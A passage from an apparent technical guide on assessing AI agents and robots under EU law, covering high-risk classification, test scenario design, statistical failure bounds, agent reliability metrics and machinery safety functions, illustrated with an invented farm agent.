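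A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the products chapter of the European Commission's draft, a farming system that chooses where to spray chemicals may qualify even if its provider only wants to save chemicals, because it could fail to account for people nearby. Under the draft, a system that forecasts yields or optimises irrigation normally does not qualify. In July 2026 the European Union narrowed the definition by excluding systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety, but a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

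Whether the farm's agent is a safety component depends on how the engineers divide the work. If the robot has its own detector that stops the blades when a person comes near, and the agent cannot switch it off, the agent's worst mistake may be ruining a row of beet. If the agent itself decides whether the path is clear, it is a safety component. The risk of ordering ten times too much seed does not make it one, because the Commission excludes purely financial loss. An agent whose robot flattens the neighbour's crop is harder to classify, because the definition covers harm to property as well as people.

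According to the draft, the product route can also apply to an add-on, a software update or a remote service, so the question remains even if the agent is sold separately from the robot.

The following table shows the main possibilities.

| Agent | Assessment before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Handles orders and routine e-mail, with high-risk uses consistently excluded | None under the AI Act, but people must be told that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
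| Ranks job applicants | Internal control by the provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Identifies people by their faces or other biometric features, where the law allows it | Internal control if the provider has applied the relevant standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Suggests diagnoses and is a medical device that needs third-party assessment | The procedure in medical device law, extended to the AI Act's requirements | 2 August 2028 |
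| Is a safety component of a machine that needs third-party assessment | The procedure in the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

An agent that a provider sells for any task at all belongs at least in the second row. Oddly, the agent with the widest range of uses, and so the hardest to test, may need no outside assessor unless its uses include biometrics or a regulated product. Its provider would have to declare that the agent meets the requirements for every high-risk use its marketing covers.

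The last row is different because the European Union moved machinery to the part of Annex I where only a few articles of the AI Act apply. The Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, among others. Until AI standards exist under machinery law, a manufacturer can use the AI Act's harmonised standards, once they are available, to gain a presumption of conformity.

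Products in these categories do not always need a notified body. Some product laws, including the Machinery Regulation, let manufacturers of certain products use internal control if they have applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Under the draft guidelines, choosing internal control does not change the classification, so a robot's AI can be high-risk even if no outside body has assessed it.

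Under a transitional rule, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A mechanical product could stay exempt for years, but providers of agents tend to replace models and tools often, so they may lose the exemption sooner.

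### When somebody else changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a company other than the original provider takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case explicitly includes general-purpose systems.

If the farmer sets the agent up to screen applicants every spring, the farm may become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. It would then have to carry out a conformity assessment, which ordinary farms aren't equipped to do. It is less clear whether a single request to "pick the best three of these twelve" counts as a change of purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

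The Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to give the new one sufficient technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and provide targeted technical access, including for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful exclusion therefore both keeps the agent out of the high-risk class and removes the original provider's duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer would have a provider's duties without the documents needed to fulfil them.

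A company that fits the agent to a robot for a high-risk use is better protected, because Article 25(4) requires the company and its suppliers of models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company will get. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Breaches of these duties can now lead to fines.

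According to Nannini and colleagues, a company that sells a general-purpose agent platform can therefore either restrict the platform's intended purpose, both in its contracts and by technical means, or design for the most demanding use it can foresee. The second option is hardly practicable, though it sounds more responsible, because the provider would have to prepare for recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnosis at once, each with its own data, experts and criteria for a good result. Most providers will restrict the purpose on paper, and a testing facility could usefully check whether they also restrict it in the software.

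### Accuracy when there is no right answer

Article 15 requires high-risk agents to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the agent is and which measures of accuracy it used. This is straightforward for a weeding robot, because an engineer can count weeds.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the requirement suits many agents badly. Accuracy presupposes a standard for right and wrong outputs, and many of the tasks people give to agents have no such standard. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, which has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities when no single allocation is correct. The Act's requirement of consistent performance does not help. Evaluators usually measure consistency as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time, and the stability of an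 accuracy figure means little if the figure itself means little.

They consider robustness more promising, because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions and can be assessed without a set of correct answers. But the Act mostly treats robustness as resistance to technical faults, which it addresses with backup systems and fail-safe plans. An agent can withstand such faults and still pursue its goal in a way nobody wanted.

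The argument is strong for some of the farm agent's tasks and weak for others. Weeding has an agreed measure. Ordering has several acceptable answers, but an assessor can check the price, quantity and delivery date. There is no single correct reply to a neighbour who complains about noise.

Yet even that reply can be clearly wrong. The agent might promise compensation the farmer has not approved, give out an employee's telephone number, or announce a quiet period and then fail to enter it in the robot's schedule. The assessor can count such errors, much as the engineer in the factory test checked that the robots finished their jobs without colliding, whatever plan they followed. A provider could then declare, for example, that the agent made an unauthorised promise in 3 of 400 test replies.

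This preserves part of the accuracy requirement. The figure measures how often the agent breaks a rule that somebody thought of beforehand, so a dull, evasive agent could get a perfect score. It also suits the farm better than the housing office, where the dispute is about which rules are fair, and testing can't settle that.

Nobody has yet specified how to report such figures under Article 15. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, want the Commission to ensure that the committee writing the harmonised standards explicitly addresses agents, including how accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks. Until the standards do so, a facility and its client have to agree on their own measure and explain it in the report.

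### An agent in a hospital

In medicine, the law forces an agent's provider to be specific about its purpose. Nannini and colleagues describe clinical agents that summarise patient records, manage appointments, process requests for insurers' approval and suggest diagnoses. One agent could do all of this with the same model and much the same scaffold.

In a scenario from Nannini and colleagues, an agent reads a patient's notes and returns a ranked list of possible conditions. Because its intended purpose includes suggesting a diagnosis, the agent is a medical device. The provider then needs a full assessment under medical device law and must meet the AI Act's requirements in parallel. Nannini and colleagues call such agents high-risk by definition, which is slightly too simple, because the AI Act's product route to high-risk status also requires that the device be of a kind that needs third-party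 assessment.

Medical devices, unlike machinery, stay under the AI Act's direct requirements. Notified bodies for medical devices can also assess compliance with those requirements if the authorities have checked their competence and independence. However, they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The agents in Coimbra avoided all this by working on an administrative task with non-clinical data. A provider with a broader product would have to separate permitted from excluded uses within the agent. It might allow summaries and exclude diagnoses, but a doctor could still ask the agent what the patient most likely has, and a capable model can produce an answer. The exclusion is credible only if the agent declines such questions or passes them on, and the assessor would have to test whether it does.

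If the provider includes diagnosis instead, the assessment is more expensive, but the agent's answers are easier to check because later examinations often show what the patient had. The assessor can then calculate how often the correct condition was among the agent's first three suggestions. There is no comparable way to check the farm's letters to neighbours.

### Assessing one application at a time

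Driving automation offers a general method for such cases. Engineers define the conditions in which an automated car should work properly, such as motorways in clear weather, rather than asking whether it can drive safely everywhere. This set of conditions is called the operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes the same for general AI models. Khlaaf argues that evaluating such a model's safety is intractable without a defined domain, because the model has too many applications and therefore too many risks. Khlaaf's solution is a separate risk assessment for each intended use, which also describes the people involved, where harm could enter, the groups that could suffer most and the assets that need protection. Khlaaf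 compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

Once the assessment is limited to weeding sugar beet, the facility can use the methods it already has. The buyer learns where the result applies, and the provider learns when the agent has left its tested domain. In a report on the agent as a whole, good results on thousands of e-mails could hide a dangerous result in weeding.

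However, the method can miss failures that arise when applications interact. Suppose the agent weeds well and writes good e-mails. On Thursday, the neighbour with the beehives asks that the robot stay away "until Friday". The agent reads the message a day late and reroutes the robot for the wrong week. Separate assessments of weeding and correspondence could both miss this. Three applications make three pairs to check and ten make 45, not counting larger combinations. Part of the remedy is to treat the combination that the farm actually uses as one application, as the envelope above does.

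It is also harder to detect when an agent has left its domain than when a car has. A car can use its sensors and map to detect that it has left the motorway or that rain has started. The farm's agent leaves its domain when a sentence in an e-mail changes the subject, perhaps from a delivery to a lorry driver's request for a job. The comparison with aircraft has a similar limit, since a passenger cannot change an airliner's function with a request, as a user can change an agent's task.

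A buyer may want a general-purpose agent because it has no fixed domain. The farmer could have bought a weeding planner, an ordering program and an e-mail assistant, but the agent was attractive because it could also handle unforeseen tasks. The farmer loses much of that benefit if the software limits the agent to a narrow range of tasks, but without such a limit the agent will spend part of its time on work that nobody has assessed.

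A sensible compromise is to limit the agent's actions more tightly than its advice. The agent acts at level L2 inside the envelope and drops to L0 outside it, where it may draft a subsidy form, for example, but the farmer checks and submits it. The farmer keeps much of the flexibility, and the assessor can concentrate on the actions the agent takes by itself. The arrangement depends on the agent recognising where the envelope ends and on the farmer reading the drafts properly, which people often stop doing after many drafts without errors.

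It also does not work for every use. An agent that ranks applicants for harvest work can affect them without sending an e-mail. Ranking applicants is normally a high-risk use even if the farmer makes the final choice, so the provider has to either exclude the advice as well as the action or have the advice assessed.

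## Choosing the test tasks and the number of runs

The farm's operating envelope sets out where the agent may work, but a task like "answering e-mail about deliveries" is too broad to test as it stands, so the engineer has to turn the envelope into scenarios. A scenario consists of a concrete starting situation, a request to the agent, the events that follow and an acceptance criterion. A run is one attempt at a scenario. How much confidence a clean test record justifies depends on the number of runs and, even more, on how the engineer chose the scenarios.

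### Drawing scenarios from the envelope

The engineer lists what can vary inside the envelope and divides each factor into classes. For weeding, these might be three bands of slope, three kinds of light, four growth stages of the beet, three soils, and a person nearby or not. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 216 combinations for weeding alone, too many to test in one season, and the agent's e-mail tasks would add more.

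Software testers often solve this problem with combinatorial testing, for example by picking a small set of scenarios in which every pair of classes occurs at least once. The method is good at finding faults, but its averages are misleading because rare situations may appear in the test as often as common ones. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7%. If the developer had promised 90%, the program would pass with the first tester and fail with the second, although both had worked carefully.

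To solve this, Wiesbrock adds probabilities to the description of the operating domain. The method starts with an ontology, a formal description of the things that can occur in the domain, their properties and their relations. The ontology divides all possible situations into classes. For an automatic train, one class might be a regional line with a tight curve, a red signal and rain. The engineer then estimates how likely each class is to occur in actual use and draws test cases in those proportions.

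A large domain has too many combinations for the engineer to write down a probability for each. The engineer therefore specifies only how common each property is on its own and how properties depend on one another, for instance that warm days are more common in summer. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. The engineer should keep dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail in all situations within a class. Wiesbrock admits that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

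The farm could take its proportions from last year's mailbox and the robot's logs. If the engineer has already run tests in other proportions, the results can be reweighted. In this invented example, the agent answered 100 test messages of each kind:

| Kind of message | Failures in 100 runs | Share of mail in winter | Share of mail in harvest season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1 | 70% | 40% |
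| Visits | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Access to fields | 12 | 10% | 40% |

The agent failed in 15 of 300 runs, or 5%. With the winter shares, the expected failure rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.3%. With the harvest shares, it is 5.6%. The agent is the same in both seasons, so a report that gives a single overall rate should also give the mix of messages used to calculate it.

Test scenarios drawn in proportion to use can miss situations that are rare but dangerous. If a walker comes close to the robot in one weeding run out of 300, there is a 37% chance that 300 representative runs contain no such encounter. The engineer therefore has to test encounters with people separately and give those tests their own acceptance criterion.

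Tests also need separate criteria for different groups of people, as with the patients in the mammogram test. Wiesbrock would require the system that an automatic train uses to detect people on the track to meet its limit separately for each skin colour.

### What a record without failures supports

Suppose the agent completes every run without a failure. Let p be its true failure rate in scenarios like those in the test, and assume that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the probability of 300 runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

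Engineers conventionally rule out any failure rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
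| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The factory planner's published score of 100% for avoiding collisions would support the claim that its failure rate is below 26% if the score came from ten runs, and below 0.03% if it came from ten thousand.

The engineer needs 299 runs without a failure to support a failure rate under 1%, or 473 runs if one fails. The number of failures allowed is part of the acceptance criterion, so the engineer has to set it before the test.

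A rule that allows no failures is hard on decent agents. An agent that fails in 0.5% of runs is twice as good as a limit of 1% requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. A fairer test needs more runs. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for the number:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the limit, p is the failure rate the provider expects, α is the risk of rejecting an agent as good as the provider expects, and β is the risk of accepting one whose failure rate equals the limit. The z values come from the normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With p₀ = 1%, p = 0.5% and both risks at 5%, the formula gives about 3,130 runs.

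That is practical for e-mail, because a facility can run thousands of simulated conversations in parallel. In the field, 3,000 weeding runs of 20 minutes each take 1,000 hours, and the season is short. A facility can therefore usually support much stricter bounds for the agent's office work than for its work with the robot, although the robot can do more harm. Simulated weeding would help if the engineer can show that the simulator predicts what happens in a field.

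### Tasks with many steps

Organising a day's weeding might take the agent fifty steps, such as reading the forecast, checking the mailbox and setting a route. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, all fifty succeed about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). For all fifty to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.98% of the time.

Real agents do not behave quite like this. They often notice and correct their mistakes. If the agent corrected half of its errors before they mattered, the share of good days would rise to 78%. But an early misunderstanding can ruin every later step. If the agent misunderstands which field is "the north field", it may then carry out forty more steps correctly but in the wrong field.

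The engineer should therefore count complete tasks rather than steps. If a provider reports that its agent took 15,000 correct steps, and these came from 300 tasks of fifty steps each, the engineer has 300 runs, and the bound on the failure rate for a whole task is about 1%.

### Repeating the same scenarios

Writing a good scenario takes time, but repeating one takes little effort, at least on a computer. Suppose the engineer writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times. These 300 runs provide less information than 300 independent runs would, because an agent that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again.

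Statisticians measure this with the within-scenario correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios. If ρ is 1, all runs of a scenario end the same way. With N runs in total and m runs per scenario,

effective number of runs = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For the farm's agent with ρ = 0.5, the effective number of runs is 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55 independent runs. If none of the 300 runs failed, the bound on the failure rate would be roughly 5.3% instead of 1%. Running each scenario a hundred times would raise the effective number only to 59, and more repeats could never raise it above 60. Three hundred different scenarios, run once each, would count as 300 independent runs if the engineer drew them independently.

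If no run fails, the engineer cannot estimate ρ from the results, because every scenario has the same result. The engineer then has to either estimate ρ from tests of an earlier version or a similar agent, or assume that ρ is 1 and count scenarios rather than runs.

### Measures of reliability

Repeated runs are still useful, because they show whether the agent does the same thing each time. Suppose a farmer wants an order placed correctly every Monday. If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts, independently each time, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in five weeks, but it has only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. AI developers often report the chance of at least one success, which suits programming, where somebody can pick the solution that works, but the farmer needs to know the chance that every order is placed correctly.

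*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions, that separate reliability from average success. The dimensions come from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | How evaluators calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded |
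| | Types of action | 1 − average difference between two runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of changes needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar resources |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail ÷ normal success rate, at most 1 |
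| | Environment | Success rate with changed data formats or tool names ÷ normal success rate, at most 1 |
| | Prompts | Success rate with reworded instructions ÷ normal success rate, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success, in groups of tasks with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success |
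| | Brier score | 1 − average squared difference between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the tasks with a broken rule (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high) |

Outcome consistency drops quickly when runs of the same task have different results. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, but four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. A task that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure is of little use without the success rate. Five runs per task are also rather few, because an agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but will score 0.2 on average by chance.

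Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 assignments for a general assistant that involve browsing the web and handling files. In the second, τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key. The team ran every task five times. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data.

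Over 24 months, success rates rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on the more open-ended GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, even though the evaluators had turned off deliberate randomness where possible. The agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

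Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and the size of the effect varied a good deal between models. This is a problem for the farm, where three people will ask for the same thing in different words. An engineer can easily test for it by having several employees write each request.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but discrimination did not improve noticeably on GAIA and got worse for some of the newest models. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but the farmer cannot use its confidence to decide which orders to check. The farm's agent works at a level of autonomy where it is supposed to ask when unsure. If its confidence does not separate likely failures from likely successes, it will ask at the wrong moments.

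Newer models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which matters to a farm that lets an agent spend money. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. Their combined safety score partly shares this weakness. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that does something terrible in 1%. A facility should set a separate limit for severe violations.

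The models in the study are no longer the newest, and a different scaffold might change the scores. But the measures are easy to adopt, because most only require running the tasks repeatedly, keeping complete logs and asking the agent how confident it is. The safety scores require judging violations. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model for this, and they list its reliability among their concerns.

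### A humanoid in simulation and a humanoid in a factory

Two results from November 2026 show how much the choice of tasks affects a success rate. In the first, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, fitting a part onto a cart and loading a washing machine. A model could practise each task five times and keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

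The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If the 100 episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Astra would run from about 51% to 70%. That range is reasonable, if anything slightly too wide, for Astra's success rate in new scenes of the same ten tasks.

The interval is much too narrow to apply to other tasks. Astra succeeded in all 30 episodes with the piano, an abacus and the cart, while no model got any laundry into the machine. Astra's other 31 successes came from the remaining six tasks. If the ten tasks were a random sample of everything people might ask a humanoid to do, the engineer would have to treat each task as one observation. The interval would then extend at least 22 points either way, from about 38% to 84%. Even this wider interval overstates the precision, since the testers chose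 the tasks deliberately.

Tests on physical robots have the same structure. The robotics company XDOF's benchmark for a two-armed robot repeats each of 16 tasks 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. If runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the 480 runs would provide about as much information as 31 independent ones. The comparison between the two models is more precise than that suggests, because both did the same tasks.

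The factory result is much higher. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announces a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots and presents it as the company's most capable of its kind. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task took or how fast the line ran.

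The 96% and 61% results do not show that the factory robot is better, because the tests differed. The factory robot was tested on one task with real brackets, and the language models on ten tasks in a simulator. Preparation also differed. The language models had five practice episodes per task. The chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the factory robot, said that the model had improved considerably after a few weeks of additional training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line, as 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*.

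A model's performance also depends heavily on how it is connected to the robot. In tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. In the factory, one model kept track of the work and another moved the arms and hands.

The 96% is hard to use even by itself because the number of attempts is missing. If it means 24 successes in 25 attempts, the interval runs from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 independent attempts, it runs from 95% to 97%. If the figure counts single brackets rather than whole containers, and a container holds ten, only about 66% of containers would be filled correctly.

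The factory trial is still more useful to a manufacturer that needs brackets sorted, because it measured that job. The simulator test is closer to what the buyer of a general-purpose agent wants to know. The farmer can't learn from either test how well an agent will direct a weeding robot.

### When nobody knows what the agent will be asked to do

All the bounds above apply only to situations like those in the test. Suppose the engineer's scenarios represent 80% of what the farm will actually ask of the agent, and 300 independent runs without a failure support a bound of 1% for that part. If nothing is known about the remaining 20%, the agent might fail every time there. The bound for all use is then

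0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

With 3,000 runs the bound falls to 20.08%, and with infinitely many it would be 20%. More runs of the same scenarios make the engineer more certain about the 80% of use they cover but provide no information about the other 20%. To bring the overall bound down to 1%, the scenarios would have to cover more than 99% of use, however many times the engineer ran them.

An agent that handles deliveries perfectly probably won't fail at every subsidy form. If it failed at 10% of the untested tasks, the overall bound would be 2.8%, which many farmers would accept. But the 10% is a guess about how well the agent's skills carry over, which the test did not measure.

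A robotics experiment shows how far off such a guess can be. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robots for eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and folding boxes, and recorded 1,000 successes in 1,000 episodes. One version of the towel-folding robot succeeded 250 times out of 250, which supports a failure rate below 1.2%. When the researchers gave a towel-folding robot towels of shapes it had not seen in training, it succeeded 80% of the time. Anyone who had assumed that the first result would hold for new towels would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 16. Going from confirming a delivery to filling in a subsidy form is a much larger change than switching to a towel of another shape.

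The engineer can narrow the gap only for the weeding robot, by using soil maps, weather records and other farms' logs to find out how often it will meet wet clay or a steep slope. Some surprises will remain, like the red weed in the Dutch test, but the robot's job stays the same.

The same work is much harder for a general-purpose agent, because the customer decides what it does. Last year's mailbox only shows what people wrote to the farm before it had an agent. Once the agent has answered e-mail well for six months, the farmer will trust it with new tasks, which changes the mix. The next customer may run a garden centre and use the same agent quite differently. Wiesbrock's reweighting can only adjust the weights of classes that the test included, so it cannot account for kinds of request that nobody thought of.

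The unknown mix of tasks is a more serious obstacle than the number of runs, because no budget lets a facility draw a representative sample from a set of tasks that nobody can describe. Clustering and long tasks make testing more expensive, but a facility with enough money and scenarios can deal with both.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, describe this problem at banks, where thousands of employees build their own agents on a shared platform. They propose a testable claim for each deployed agent, tied to bounds much like the farm's envelope and to the controls that enforce them. The claim lapses if the agent operates outside those bounds. They consider such a claim too broad to mean much for a whole platform, whose domain is "open by construction". For the platform, they propose a narrower claim about what none of its agents can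 do, which doesn't cover whether any agent does its work well.

The farm can use the same idea. Suppose the agent may only write drafts for requests outside its envelope, and software decides which requests those are. If the software catches 95% of the requests in the untested fifth, only 1% of all requests reach the agent without either a relevant test or a check by the farmer. Even if the agent got all of those wrong, it would make unchecked mistakes in at most 0.8 × 1% + 1% = 1.8% of all requests. Further testing of that software lowers the bound far more than another thousand runs of weeding and deliveries. But the 95% has to hold for requests that nobody has foreseen, so the engineer needs people who will try hard to get unusual requests past the software.

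## Testing the limits placed on the agent

A laboratory can test some limits on an agent without knowing what anyone will ask the agent to do. If software blocks every order above 500 euros that the farmer has not approved, it should do so whether the order is for seed, diesel or a second-hand tractor, and the engineer does not have to predict which. Not knowing the mix of tasks therefore matters much less for testing limits than for estimating how well the agent will work. Makers of industrial robots already use this approach, adding functions that protect people when a robot's program is wrong instead of trying to prove that the program is right in every situation.

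### Safety functions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as a function that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Common safety functions limit a machine's speed or force, keep it at a distance from people, or stop it.

Suppose the weeding robot drives at 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop after its sensor detects somebody. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, and the robot covers at most 0.5 metres. The sensor must therefore detect people from at least 1.3 metres away, plus a margin for measurement error. The engineer can measure the stopping time on the steepest and wettest ground in the operating envelope. The result applies whether the robot is weeding or driving back to the barn.

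Robots that work beside people without a fence often limit their force instead. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for installing industrial robots, now contains limits for contact where the robot clamps part of the body, such as a hand, and for contact where it pushes a person who can move away. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for large or padded surfaces. A laboratory can check both limits by letting the robot run into a measuring instrument, whatever job the robot was doing.

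### Performance levels

A safety function also has to work when somebody needs it. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades this reliability in five performance levels. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to work, even if nobody is near the machine at the time. The last column shows how many hours of testing without a failure correspond to the upper limit of each level, using the bound of about 3 divided by the number of hours.

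| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to confirm the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | 1 million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

The previous edition of ISO 10218 required level d for safety functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition sets a default for each function. For example, the emergency stop needs level c. The protective stop needs level d, as does the function that keeps a robot at a reduced speed of 250 millimetres per second or less. A designer can choose another level after a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots usually need only level b.

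Nobody can confirm level d just by watching a robot, because it would take three million hours, or about 342 years of continuous operation. A weeding robot that works 600 hours a season would need 5,000 seasons.

Engineers calculate the figure from the circuits and components instead. Suppose the robot's stop circuit fails dangerously once in 100 years of operation on average. That is about 1.1 failures per million hours, or level c. The designer adds a second circuit, and the robot checks both every day, so it fails to stop only if both circuits fail before the next check. Two separate faults on the same day are so rare that they hardly count. But if one fault in ten, such as water in a shared connector, disables both circuits, the rate is about 0.11 per million hours, which is level d. (The standard's own method is more detailed and includes rules for software.)

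A laboratory can then check the design by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose. Engineers cut a cable or freeze a sensor reading and see whether the robot stops. This takes days, while waiting for the faults to happen on their own would take centuries.

The calculation covers faults in the equipment, but a camera with no fault can still miss a person kneeling between the rows. Component catalogues don't list how often a detector trained by machine learning will do this. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes an imaginary forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. To estimate how often a detector will miss someone, the engineer has to test it with many people, postures and kinds of light, and again needs to know which situations occur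 in use. Limits on speed, force and position transfer well to robots directed by agents because a simple measurement triggers them, but limits that depend on recognising something are harder to verify.

ISO 10218 would not cover the farm's robot. According to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), the standard's first part applies to industrial environments, treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and excludes service robots in places open to the public. EN ISO 18497:2024, a four-part standard for automated farm machinery, is a closer match. It covers machine design, protection from obstacles, zones for autonomous operation, and verification methods.

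Both standards are currently harmonised under the Machinery Directive. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cited them in September 2026. The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, and the European Commission's whole list of cited standards lapses the same day. The standards will need to be cited again under the Regulation for manufacturers to keep their presumption of conformity.

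### When stopping is dangerous

A wheeled weeding robot is usually safe once its wheels and blades stop. A humanoid robot needs its motors to stay upright, so it may fall on somebody if it loses power. IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, points out that most existing standards assume robots are fixed or stable when standing still. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO noted that the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots and that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility.

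The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. ISO limits it to industrial workplaces where public access is restricted or forbidden, and plans a second part on integrating the robots into applications. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026. A testing facility can already measure how a humanoid falls, but it has no finished standard to compare the result with.

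The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to cut the energy supply to its actuators, the parts that move it, after a normal stop. It also requires that a power failure not create a hazard. A humanoid could sit down before it cuts the power, but it would need enough reserve energy to do that in a power failure. The regulation also allows a machine to leave the power on after a stop for operational reasons, if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

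Software agents have a milder version of this problem. If the farmer stops the agent after it cancels one seed order but before it places the next, the farm has no seed. The test plan therefore has to define a safe state for each kind of task, as well as check that the stop button works.

### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

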